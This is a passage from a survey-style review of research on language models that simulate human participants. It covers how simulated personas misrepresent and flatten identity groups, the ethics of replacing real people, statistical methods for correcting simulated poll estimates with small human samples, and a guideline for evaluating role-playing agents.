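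Anthis and colleagues consider simulations ready for pilot and exploratory studies. In a pilot study, a researcher can look for confusing instructions or estimate how large an effect might be before recruiting people. An exploratory study aims to generate hypotheses, so missing an interesting possibility may be worse than pursuing a false one. Larooij and Törnberg's platform fits the exploratory use, and they describe its results as a starting point for further research. Its most useful result may be the unexpected prediction that a chronological feed gives extreme users more influence, which researchers could test on a real platform.

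Anthis and colleagues regard complete studies without human participants as the most difficult use, especially where an experiment on people would be impossible, such as a test of a large-scale government policy. They encourage researchers to publish a simulation's predictions, together with forecasts from human experts, before collecting human data. For a system too large to test as a whole, they suggest testing individual components on people. In a simulated social network, one such component is how often users share a post. That test would have to be very precise, because in the cascade example an error of one percentage point, too small for most surveys to detect, doubled the predicted spread.

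## How simulated people misrepresent real groups

A simulated population can produce usable totals and still portray some of its members badly. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) tested for two such faults. Misportrayal occurs when a model playing a member of a group answers the way outsiders imagine its members would. Flattening occurs when the model's answers make the group's members seem more alike than they are.

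The study covers 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. It used four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, the smallest Llama 2, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a small model whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training data. For each identity and question, the researchers collected 100 answers from people with that identity, 100 from outsiders imitating or speaking about them, and 100 from each model. The 3,200 participants answered in their own words, because multiple-choice answers hide how people talk about themselves. One question was what it is like to belong to the group, and others concerned political topics such as immigration. Some tasks required a judgement, such as whether a message was offensive.

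### Insiders and outsiders

To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues deleted words like "woman" and "Black person" from every answer so that these labels would not affect the result. They then used an embedding model to measure how far each model answer was from the most similar insider answer and from the most similar outsider answer, and tested whether the two average distances differed significantly. Five other measures used average distances, overlap in wording, or ratings of the answers on a five-point scale.

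Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about belonging to the group, and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows how many placed the model significantly closer to the outsiders, for the identities where this happened most:

| Persona | Life as a member (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
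| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | | 27 |
| Woman | | 26 |

The judgement tasks showed no such pattern, probably because identity made little difference to anyone's answers there.

All six measures use the same answers, so the counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Some measures also mix the two faults. If insiders' answers vary more than outsiders' imitations, a model's answers will on average be further from the insiders' answers, even if both groups have the same typical answer. For many identities, insiders' answers did not differ significantly from outsiders' imitations. They differed more clearly for Black people, but the Black personas were not among those that mostly resembled outsiders.

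The problem is easier to see in individual answers. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border. Blind voters can have opinions on immigration for the same reasons as anyone else, but a sighted person imagining a blind voter may think of the blindness first.

Wang and colleagues trace this misrepresentation to the training text. Web pages rarely include their author's race or disability, so a model has little chance to learn how blind people write about immigration. The words "blind person" appear mainly in text about blind people, much of it by people who can see. White personas may have the same problem because white people seldom mention their own race, so the texts that mention it often come from others.

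### Flattening and caricature

The researchers measured flattening in four ways: how many of an answer's phrases were rare in the other answers, the average distance between the answers' embeddings, the total variance of those embeddings, and how many points of the five-point scale appeared among 100 answers. On nearly every measure, all four models' answers varied less than people's for every identity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points.

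The models' answers about being non-binary, for example, repeatedly mentioned people who ignore one's pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they". But one human participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who counts as non-binary. The models also made identities more distinct from one another than human insiders did, and even more distinct than outsiders imitating them did.

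Wang and colleagues attribute this lack of variety to the models' initial training, which rewards predicting likely text. Later training on human preferences is a more likely cause, as it is for the narrow spread of silicon samples, but Wizard Vicuna's answers also varied little. The prompt may be part of the cause too, because every answer to "speak as a woman" starts from the same few words, which leave out how women differ in age, income, religion and much else.

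An earlier measure separates ordinary differences between groups from caricature. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as a portrayal that sets a persona apart by exaggerating its typical features. They first check whether a classifier can tell the persona's text from that of an unspecified "person". If it can, they compute:

Exaggeration = (s − s₀) ÷ (s₁ − s₀)

Here s measures how strongly a text leans towards words typical of the persona rather than the topic. This measure is s₀ when an unspecified person writes about the topic, and s₁ when the persona writes about nothing in particular. If s₀ is 0.1, s₁ is 0.5 and s is 0.4, the score is 0.75, so the text is much closer to a generic statement of identity than to a comment on the topic.

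In a simulated online forum with 15 GPT-4 personas, caricature scores were highest for the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. For instance, a non-binary persona's posts about computers were mostly about identity. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so asking a narrower question is a simple precaution for researchers.

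The method needs no human answers, so it can't show how real members of a group would write. It can also miss stereotypes. Simulated women got low scores even though their posts were often about housework, including one that praised a new vacuum cleaner.

### Race in self-descriptions

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models with people more directly. They asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what they value and how they spend an average day. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as matching personas. Each model received four descriptions of each participant, ranging from race alone to a profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

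The researchers looked for words that were significantly more common in one racial group's texts than in those of White personas. For Hispanic personas, these included "abuela", "salsa" and "heritage", and for Black personas, "resilience", "jazz" and "Atlanta". The distinctive words of Black human participants included "skills", "career" and "friends". Human participants of all races wrote mostly about work, family and daily life.

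They also measured how much the answers within each group differed in meaning. These scores are for personas with race as their only trait:

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

People's answers were about equally varied in every group, but the models' answers were much less varied for minority personas than for White personas. Giving only race in the prompt should reduce variety, but White personas got no more detail than the others, so this doesn't explain the difference between groups. The human groups are small, with 21 to 28 people each. The scores are also only useful for comparison with each other. The printed formula, an average distance between embeddings, can't give values much above 1 for groups of this size, so the scores must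 be on a different scale.

### Party as a stereotype

Stereotyped inference also affects survey answers. In a working draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had about 30 models predict the answers of more than 17,000 Americans to 30 policy questions from a 2021 election survey. The best models got 72 per cent of individual answers right, making about a third fewer errors than always guessing the majority opinion would.

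The models relied heavily on party membership, and much less on the other facts in a profile. In all but one of the 27 models tested on this, simulated Democrats and Republicans stood further apart on an overall left-right scale than real ones, usually by more than double. (Verasight's simulated partisans were too moderate, but its system had asked for probabilities.)

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. A single underlying dimension explained more of the variation among personas than among people, so a persona's view on one issue reveals more about its other views than a real person's does. An analyst looking for voters with unusual combinations of opinions, whom a campaign might persuade, would find too few among the personas.

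Shor and colleagues conclude that models do substantially worse for rare groups, such as Black Republicans. Their detailed results for GPT-3.5 are more mixed:

| Group | Respondents | Average error (points) | Issues with the correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

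The average error was slightly lower for Black Republicans than for White ones, so a group's rarity alone doesn't explain the error. But GPT-3.5 identified the majority opinion among Black Republicans on only half of the issues, no better than chance. If a group's real opinion is almost evenly divided, a moderate error is enough to make the wrong side look like the majority.

### Flattering portraits

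A stereotype can be complimentary, which makes it harder to notice for a reader who is checking for insults. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit, a program that scores text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) gave Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and Hispanic participants an average of 0.48. The personas were proud of their roots and had overcome hardship.

Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, found the same positive tone in personas of Bangladeshis. They defined eight personas by party, religion or gender, and a sociologist wrote 100 questions on subjects such as the Liberation War and the 2024 uprising. Seven models answered as the personas, and people who identified with each persona answered the same questions. The models used words like "harmony" and "freedom" more often than people did,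 and "violence" and "corruption" less often.

Three Bangladeshi annotators marked 87 per cent of the human answers as good, compared with 62 per cent for the best model, GPT-5, and 37 per cent for the worst, AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large. Jamba's share fell to 25 per cent for supporters of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party and 27 per cent for Buddhists. An answer counted as good if it fully answered the question, so the score measures knowledge and explanation as much as resemblance to the group. A real Buddhist with little to say about land law, for example, would have lowered the human score.

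In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten caregivers and professionals tested a system that creates personas of people with Down syndrome. They found much of the content accurate, including the routines and the kinds of support, but thought the personas sounded too polished, too wordy and always cheerful. Several said the personas had no bad days or struggles, which repeats the common belief that people with Down syndrome are simply happy. The system also offered no ages above 40, because its source data stopped there, and participants took this as an outdated assumption about life expectancy.

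### Names, interviews and longer profiles

If labels make a model draw on text about a group, names might make it draw on text by the group's members. Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, which are distinctive of a group in US census data. The answers of Black personas usually moved closer to those of real group members, though not all the way. White names helped less. Names also can't help with two of the groups with the worst results, because a name doesn't show that someone is blind or non-binary.

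Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested prompt wording more systematically. They combined three ways of assigning the role ("You are...", "Think of..." and a short interview in which the persona has already stated their race and gender) with three ways of conveying identity (a surname with a title, a plain description, and a description with category labels). Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender.

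Using names or an interview format reduced the number of words that set a group apart from White or male personas. Both methods also nearly eliminated a failure in which a model answered English prompts wholly or partly in another language. When told to "Think of a Hispanic woman" or "Think of a Hispanic man", OLMo 2 32B did this in 99 per cent of its self-descriptions, compared with none in the interview format.

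On survey questions, only the interview brought simulated answers closer to real opinion. For the best model, the average Wasserstein distance between the two was 0.14 with a plain description, 0.14 with names and 0.12 with an interview. Names can also mislead models. Some portrayed Mr Jeanbaptiste, whose surname is associated with Black Americans, as a Parisian.

Even the order of the facts in a prompt can change the results. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same 200 profiles with the facts in 100 random orders. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 per cent across the runs. The standard deviation was only 4 points, but a researcher who runs a simulation once can't tell where in the range the result lies.

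To counter flattening, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature. At 1.4, the model produced gibberish that was as varied as human text in phrasing but still less varied in meaning.

Simulated people were more successful when the aim was only to collect varied ideas, such as possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. Personas made of everyday details, such as a favourite meal and a cat's name, produced the widest range of answers on three of the four models. On all four, the widest range could be reached without specifying race, gender, age or disability. The comparison somewhat favours the everyday personas, since their answers often repeated the details. The test also did not measure accuracy, because it had no human answers for comparison.

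*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* gives a more optimistic view of personas in general, attributing bias and low diversity mainly to a lack of detail. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' results support this only in part. Going from race alone to the full profile raised the overall diversity score from 1.62 to 1.71, about a third of the way to the 1.91 that real people scored, and the personas still dwelt on race. A biography or interview would add far more than five facts, but a model that writes the biography can introduce stereotypes, much as generated biographies moved simulated votes to the left.

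### Different kinds of harm

Wrong estimates are the easiest harm to recognise, because a survey of the real group would expose them. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the profiles of 978 survey respondents and warns that errors about particular groups can mislead public consultation and policy design. For example, an agency that underestimates how much a community worries about flooding may hold its meetings elsewhere.

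Stereotypes are harder to catch when they look like data. When Amidei and colleagues raised the personas' scores for psychoticism, the models produced many more non-binary people. In a spreadsheet, that would look like a correlation between a personality trait and a gender identity, and a reader who didn't know that models had generated the data might mistake it for a real finding about people.

Accurate survey estimates do not prevent caricature. In Lutz and colleagues' tests, the best model's survey answers were closest to real opinion for Black personas and furthest for White ones. Yet "resilience" and "strength" were among the words that most often distinguished the self-descriptions of simulated Black women. A company could therefore validate its personas on multiple-choice questions and still publish caricatures when it uses them to write advertising.

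The third harm is that people lose their say in decisions that affect them. A disability charity might ask simulated blind users about a new ticket machine and never invite any real ones. This harm can occur even if every simulated answer is correct.

### Would an accurate replacement be acceptable?

Wang and colleagues argue that replacing marginalised people with simulations is often unacceptable, because others have long spoken for these groups. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind people. Relatives and caregivers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. Wang and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Katrina Geddes, who warns that once people's decisions are easy to predict, letting them decide for themselves will seem inefficient.

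They object most to replacing people with models when only a member of the group can validly answer the question, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. The answer is then a kind of testimony, and a model that predicted its words perfectly would still not have had the experience. They consider replacement more defensible for labelling offensive messages in a dataset too large for people to read, for pilot studies, and for material that would distress participants.

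Anyone making this argument has to explain why ordinary polls are acceptable, since a poll also uses the answers of 1,000 people to represent millions who were never asked. Statisticians even estimate opinion in small groups by using information from larger ones. So being represented by a calculation can't be wrong in itself. But in a poll, some members of the public did answer, and they could refuse or say "don't know". In a consultation, they can also object to the question, raise a problem nobody had thought of, or change their minds after hearing the options. A simulation fixed in advance to match their present opinions leaves all of this out. The objection is therefore strong when a simulation is used for a consultation, but weak when it is used to try out a questionnaire.

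Checking a simulation's accuracy also requires the people it replaces. Nobody can know whether simulated blind users answer correctly without asking real blind users, and the check must be repeated as opinions and ticket machines change.

Supporters of simulation reply that surveys hardly reach some groups, so the alternative is often no data at all. Black Republicans made up 0.7 per cent of the respondents in Shor and colleagues' data, which would be about seven people in a typical poll of 1,000. Pollsters don't usually publish results for so few people, but even a sample that small could be more accurate than GPT-3.5, which was off by 27 points. If the group were evenly divided, a random sample of seven would be off by about 16 points on average, and a random sample of two by 25. Newer models may do better, but checking that would require surveying the group.

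Simulated answers are weakest for the people with the least data. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that 37 per cent of the world's population had never used the internet. Training data contains little writing by these people, and researchers have few surveys to check the model's answers against.

The case for using proxies is stronger for people who can't easily answer a survey themselves. Wu and colleagues defend caregivers as proxies for people with Down syndrome who can't give direct feedback, citing research in which caregivers reported accurately on emotional and physical wellbeing. But a caregiver knows a particular person, while a model has only text about the group. Autistic people's experience also shows that even a close relative can have different priorities. Wu and colleagues' own study had no participants with Down syndrome, though they hope to involve them in later work.

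Many other groups are rarely surveyed only because nobody has designed a survey to include enough of them. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recruited extra Native Americans and ended up with 22 among their 126 participants. Paying those 22 people $5 each cost $110. Twenty-two is far too few for an opinion poll, but it was enough to show that Native Americans describe themselves in much more varied ways than the models described them.

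## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Twenty-two Native American participants were enough to show that a model's portrayal of them was too uniform. With a few hundred participants, a researcher can also correct a simulation's estimates. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed a way to do this, the mixed-subjects design:

1. Survey a small sample of people.
2. Simulate each of these people's answers to the same question.
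3. Use the same model and prompt to simulate a much larger sample of people whom nobody surveys.
4. Measure the gap between real and simulated answers in the small sample, and use it to correct the result from the large one.

The statistical method behind the design is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023 for predictions from any machine-learning model. Later that year, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that controls how much the predictions count. For an average or a percentage, the estimate is:

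Estimate = Ȳ + λ (F_N − F_n)

Here Ȳ is the average answer of the n people surveyed, F_n is the average answer of their simulated counterparts, and F_N is the average answer of the N other simulated people. If λ is 0, the estimate is Ȳ and doesn't use the simulation. If λ is 1, it is F_N + (Ȳ − F_n), the large simulation's average plus the full gap between the surveyed people and their simulated counterparts.

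### A worked example

A pollster simulates 5,000 people, and 60 per cent of them approve of a policy. The pollster also surveys 200 real people and simulates each of them. Of the real people, 50 per cent approve, compared with 58 per cent of their simulated counterparts. The model overstates approval by eight points in this sample. Full correction subtracts that whole gap from the first estimate, giving 60 + (50 − 58) = 52 per cent.

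The corrected estimate is two points above the human result because the model gives 58 per cent for the 200 people and 60 per cent for the 5,000. This difference suggests that the 200 are slightly less approving than the population. The model's bias affects both figures, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

How far to trust that signal depends on how well the model predicts individuals. In this example, it matches 70 per cent of them:

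| | Counterpart approves | Counterpart disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves | 39% | 11% |
| Person disapproves | 19% | 31% |

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate, where Y is a real answer and F a simulated one:

Variance = Var(Y)/n + λ² Var(F) (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Y, F)/n

For yes-or-no answers, Var(Y) is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 and Var(F) is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436. The covariance is the share of pairs in which both approve, minus the share expected by chance: 0.39 − 0.50 × 0.58 = 0.10. With full correction, the variance is:

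0.25/200 + 0.2436 × (1/200 + 1/5,000) − 2 × 0.10/200 = 0.001517

Full correction makes the estimate noisier than one from the 200 humans alone, which has a variance of 0.25/200 = 0.00125. The model is wrong about 30 per cent of individuals, and which of them end up in the sample depends on chance. This adds more uncertainty than the simulation removes.

The best weight is:

λ = Cov(Y, F) ÷ [(1 + n/N) × Var(F)] = 0.10 ÷ (1.04 × 0.2436) = 0.395

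The estimate is then 50 + 0.395 × (60 − 58) = 50.8 per cent, with a variance of 0.001053. Dividing 0.25 by the variance gives the effective sample size, the number of humans who would produce an equally precise estimate on their own:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 humans alone | 50% | 6.9 | 200 |
| Full correction | 52% | 7.6 | 165 |
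| Best weight | 50.8% | 6.4 | 237 |

### What determines the gain

With the best weight, the effective sample size depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated answers:

Effective sample size = n ÷ [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)]

In the example, ρ is 0.10 ÷ √(0.25 × 0.2436), or about 0.41. Digital twins with full records reached only about 0.2 in Columbia's mega-study. At that correlation, 200 humans are worth 200 ÷ (1 − 0.04 × 5,000/5,200) = 208. The next table shows other correlations, assuming that simulated answers vary as much as real ones:

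| Correlation | Best weight | Full correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 122 |
| 0.3 | 219 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 263 | 192 |
| 0.7 | 378 | 313 |
| 0.9 | 904 | 833 |

Full correction helps only when the correlation is above roughly 0.5. Simulating more people adds little precision once they far outnumber the humans in the sample. In the worked example, simulating a million people instead of 5,000 would raise the effective sample size from 237 to 239. For yes-or-no answers, Chen, Guo and Li show that when the samples are large, no other unbiased method could produce a more precise estimate from the same predictions.

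The same approach works for experiments. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that corrects the average in each condition. It allows the predictions a different weight in each condition, since a model may predict one better than the other. The software can also divide a budget between people and predictions. In the paper's demonstration, $5,000 pays for 1,000 people at $5 each, or for 970 people and predictions for another 7,500. The second option is as precise as a sample of about 1,900 people. But van Loon and Kanopka generated the data themselves, with correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 between predictions and human answers. At a correlation of 0.2, spending the same money on 990 people and 5,000 simulated answers would estimate an average only as precisely as a sample of about 1,024 people.

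### Conditions for a valid correction

The human sample has to represent the target population, because the correction removes the model's error but not the sample's. If the 200 people are volunteers who approve at 50 per cent while the public approves at 40, the corrected estimate will be about ten points too high. The researcher must also draw the personas from the target population or weight them to match it. Otherwise, the difference between the two simulated averages may reflect only a different mix of personas.

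The researcher also has to measure the gap with human answers to each question, because a model that overstates approval of one policy by eight points may understate approval of another. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains that a firm wants to collect more human answers where the simulation is less informative, but can't measure how informative it is until people have answered. For example, the model might distinguish well between people who would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte and people who wouldn't, but give nearly everyone the same answer about banning gas stoves.

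Leakage is less of a problem here than in most tests of simulations. The model's training data must not include the answers of the people in the study, but it can include published results for the same question. If the model only repeats a national figure, its answers will not distinguish between individuals, and the best weight for those answers will be close to zero.

The method's guarantees apply to large samples. With few people, the estimated weight is uncertain and can fit chance patterns in their answers. Van Loon and Kanopka recommend estimating the weight on one half of the sample and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves.

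### Gains in real studies

Published gains from adding simulated answers are small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13 per cent. For a simple average, that gain would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between human and simulated answers.

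Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested three questions from two American surveys. These asked what people had eaten in the past day, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. Four small models simulated the respondents, with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, and 100 people supplied the correction:

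| | Average error, relative to the true value | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 35 to 86% | |
| Full correction | 7 to 19% | −14 to −73% |
| Best weight | 3 to 5% | +1 to +14% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from the 100 people's answers, which alone would have been nearly as precise. Krsteski and colleagues also found that a researcher with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for the correction rather than for fine-tuning.

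Even a gain of 14 per cent may partly duplicate what pollsters already achieve by weighting, because it is measured against an unweighted average of the human answers. The usual weighting by age and education also corrects for chance imbalances in the sample. A simulation based on the same characteristics has no further information about the respondents, so it can only help by estimating how those characteristics relate to the answer.

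### Counting a simulation as extra respondents

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, take a different approach, using a model's prediction for the whole population. They define a simulation's worth as r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. A researcher can then treat the prediction as r extra respondents in a weighted average with n real ones, where c is the predicted share:

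Estimate = (n × Ȳ + r × c) ÷ (n + r)

Across 961 questions from older surveys, the answers from each of 16 models were as informative as those of between 6 and 23 human respondents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best. On 250 poll questions from after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49. Combining all 16 models on the older surveys raised the top figure only from 23 to 25, because the models made mostly the same errors. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

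This method adds the equivalent of a fixed number of respondents, whereas the mixed-subjects design multiplies the size of the human sample. With r = 23, a sample of 20 humans is as informative as one of 43. In a mixed-subjects design with a correlation of 0.2, the same 20 humans would be as informative as only about 21. At that correlation, the mixed-subjects design gains more when the sample has over 550 humans.

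But the fixed number of respondents that a prediction counts as is an average over many questions, and a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. If a prediction is 30 points off and counts as 23 respondents alongside 20 humans, it moves the estimate about 16 points away from the true value. The mixed-subjects design avoids this by measuring the gap between simulated and human answers separately for each question.

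Human answers were more valuable when Bang and colleagues put them in the prompt. On weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 31 respondents. It was worth 39 when its prompt contained the results of three other questions from the same survey, and 51 when it contained results from half of the survey. Recent results from other pollsters hardly helped. For estimates of a subgroup, giving the strongest model the overall result for the same question increased its worth from 27 members of the group to 163. A pollster could use this to improve estimates for small groups, provided the survey already has enough people to make the overall result reliable. When a pollster had asked the same question within the previous five weeks, the old result alone was worth 286 respondents, far more than any model without access to it.

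### When informal checks are enough

Many researchers skip the correction. They show that a model reproduces some human results and then use it on related questions. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues call this heuristic validation. The evidence may be that simulated effects have the right direction, that they correlate with human ones, or that readers can't tell simulated answers from real ones.

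Hullman and colleagues argue that such evidence can't justify a conclusion about people's answers to a new question. Drawing on *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025), they give two conditions under which simulated answers can replace human ones without correction. First, there must be no leakage from the test or from the wider set of questions under study. Second, the replacement must not change the averages and relationships that the analysis depends on.

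A model can violate the second condition even if its errors are small and average out to zero. For example, Democrats and Republicans might both donate $50 on average, while a model predicts $55 for one party and $45 for the other. The overall average is right, but the predicted $10 gap between the parties isn't real. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, Egami and colleagues ran a regression with predicted labels that were 90 per cent accurate. The estimate was off by about 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

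A simulation that works on one subject may also fail on another. In the replication study by Cui and colleagues, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77 to 42 per cent on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. To confirm that the second condition holds on a new topic, a researcher would need the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

To generalise from a test without correcting each answer, a researcher can list every scenario of interest in advance, such as all versions of a bargaining game with different stakes and numbers of players, and test a random selection on people. The model's accuracy on that selection is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised some of the scenarios. This shows how far off the model tends to be, but it doesn't remove the bias.

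Hullman and colleagues consider informal checks enough when a simulation only helps decide what to study next and people then provide the evidence. Such uses include the pilot studies that Anthis and colleagues have in mind and choosing which published findings to replicate. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models, likewise accepts simulations for piloting the direction of an effect but not for replacing a human sample. The best model scored 0.81 on the audit's overall measure, about the same as a statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers (0.82) and below the real answers of the same people (0.89).

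Exploration has its own risks, because many effects in the behavioural sciences are small and a slight bias can reverse their sign. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Manning and colleagues in which simulations got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects.

For confirmatory research, which tests a specific claim about people, Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical correction. Broska helped develop one of the methods they recommend. They acknowledge that a researcher who has surveyed enough people to measure a model's bias reliably may already have enough to answer the question without the model. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman (2025) puts the gains so far at no more than about 15 per cent. She attributes this partly to the unpredictability of people's answers, which better models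 can't change. A gain of that size can still be worth the extra work in a large trial of a health intervention, where recruiting 15 per cent more people would be expensive.

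## A guideline for evaluating role-playing agents

Researchers build role-playing agents to populate a simulated town, train teachers or help novelists develop characters. It is less obvious how to evaluate agents for these uses than for a simulated poll, which is meant to estimate a particular figure. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers often choose their metrics arbitrarily, which makes studies hard to compare. They reviewed existing evaluations and turned the most common choices into a guideline.

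### The review

Chen and colleagues searched four academic databases for papers from January 2021 to December 2024. The search returned 1,676 papers, or 1,573 without duplicates. Two researchers screened the titles and abstracts, read the promising papers in full and kept 122.

The guideline covers only studies whose agents simulate human-like behaviour that involves thinking, such as reasoning or planning. It excludes agents that can only carry out closed-ended tasks or choose from predefined actions, which in principle rules out every multiple-choice poll. Some survey simulations were still included, among them Stanford's digital twins. But the guideline cites neither *Out of One, Many* nor Bisbee and colleagues' test of silicon samples, so it reflects little of the early evidence on simulated polls.

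Two researchers separately coded the same fifth of the papers and then agreed on a set of categories. Each coded half of the remaining papers and checked the other's half, and a third researcher looked for discrepancies. The researchers don't report how often the coders agreed before discussing their differences, so it is hard to know how clear-cut the categories are.

The coding produced six kinds of persona content, seven kinds of task and seven categories of metric:

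| Metric category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Success at the task | Accuracy of predictions |
| Psychological | The agent's personality and emotions, or people's reactions to it | Big Five personality test |
| External alignment | Match with facts or with human behaviour | Agreement between a model's and people's ratings |
| Internal consistency | Match between an agent's traits and its behaviour | Whether a shy persona acts shyly |
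| Social and decision-making | Interactions and their outcomes | Number of conflicts between agents |
| Content and textual | Quality and variety of the text | Similarity to a reference text |
| Bias, fairness and ethics | Stereotypes and unbalanced content | Cheng and colleagues' exaggeration score |

Each category can contain agent-oriented metrics, which measure whether an agent portrays its persona coherently, whatever the task, and task-oriented metrics, which measure how well it does a specific task.

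### Choosing metrics in two steps

For each kind of persona content, Chen and colleagues worked out which categories of agent-oriented metric earlier studies had used most often, and they generally recommend the top three. They did the same for tasks and task-oriented metrics. A researcher applies the results in two steps:

1. List what the persona contains and take the recommended categories for each item.
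2. Identify the task and add the categories recommended for it.

If the results lead the researcher to change the agent or the task, both steps start again.

| Persona content | Recommended categories |
|---|---|
| Demographic information | Psychological, internal consistency, external alignment |
| Beliefs and values | Psychological, bias |
| Psychological traits | Psychological, internal consistency, content |
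| Activity history | External alignment, internal consistency, content |
| Skills and expertise | External alignment, internal consistency, content |
| Social relationships | Psychological, external alignment, social |

| Task | Recommended categories |
|---|---|
| Simulated individuals | Psychological, performance, internal consistency |
| Simulated society | Social, performance, psychological |
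| Opinion dynamics | Performance, external alignment, bias |
| Decision-making | Social, performance, psychological |
| Psychological experiments | Psychological, content, performance |
| Educational training | Psychological, performance, content |
| Writing | Content, psychological, performance |

Chen and colleagues found no established agent-oriented metrics to count for social relationships, so they derived that row from social exchange theory, which explains relationships through reciprocal exchanges.

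The guideline lists performance metrics for all seven tasks, but it lists external alignment metrics only for opinion dynamics, which includes simulating political views. For the other six tasks, a researcher can complete the second step without using any metric from the category meant for comparisons with people.

### A good example and a bad one

Chen and colleagues illustrate the guideline with two case studies. Their good example is the simulated town of Smallville. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to run the town's 25 inhabitants, each of whom began as a one-paragraph description. Software recorded what each agent observed and retrieved the most relevant, recent and important memories before the agent acted. The model also drew general conclusions from these memories and wrote daily plans.

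After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories and their plans, and asked how they would react to events such as a burning breakfast. One hundred people ranked five sets of answers by believability. Four sets came from agents with different degrees of access to their memories. Crowdworkers wrote the fifth after watching a replay of the agent's life. In scores calculated from the rankings, agents with full access got 29.9, the crowdworkers 23.0 and agents with no access 21.2.

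The raters found the full agents more believable than crowdworkers playing the same characters. The crowdworkers weren't trained actors, so this doesn't show that the agents surpassed human ability. But if people can score lower than a simulation of people, believability isn't a good measure of how closely the simulation resembles them.

Park and colleagues also measured what happened in the town as a whole. One agent planned a Valentine's Day party, and by the end 13 agents knew about it. Five of the 12 invited agents came. The number of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300. Without data from a real town, a reader can't tell whether friendships and news spread at a realistic rate. The agents were probably too agreeable, since the party's host rarely rejected a suggestion, even when it didn't suit her, and gradually took on other agents' interests.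 The researchers write that such agents should never replace real human input in studies.

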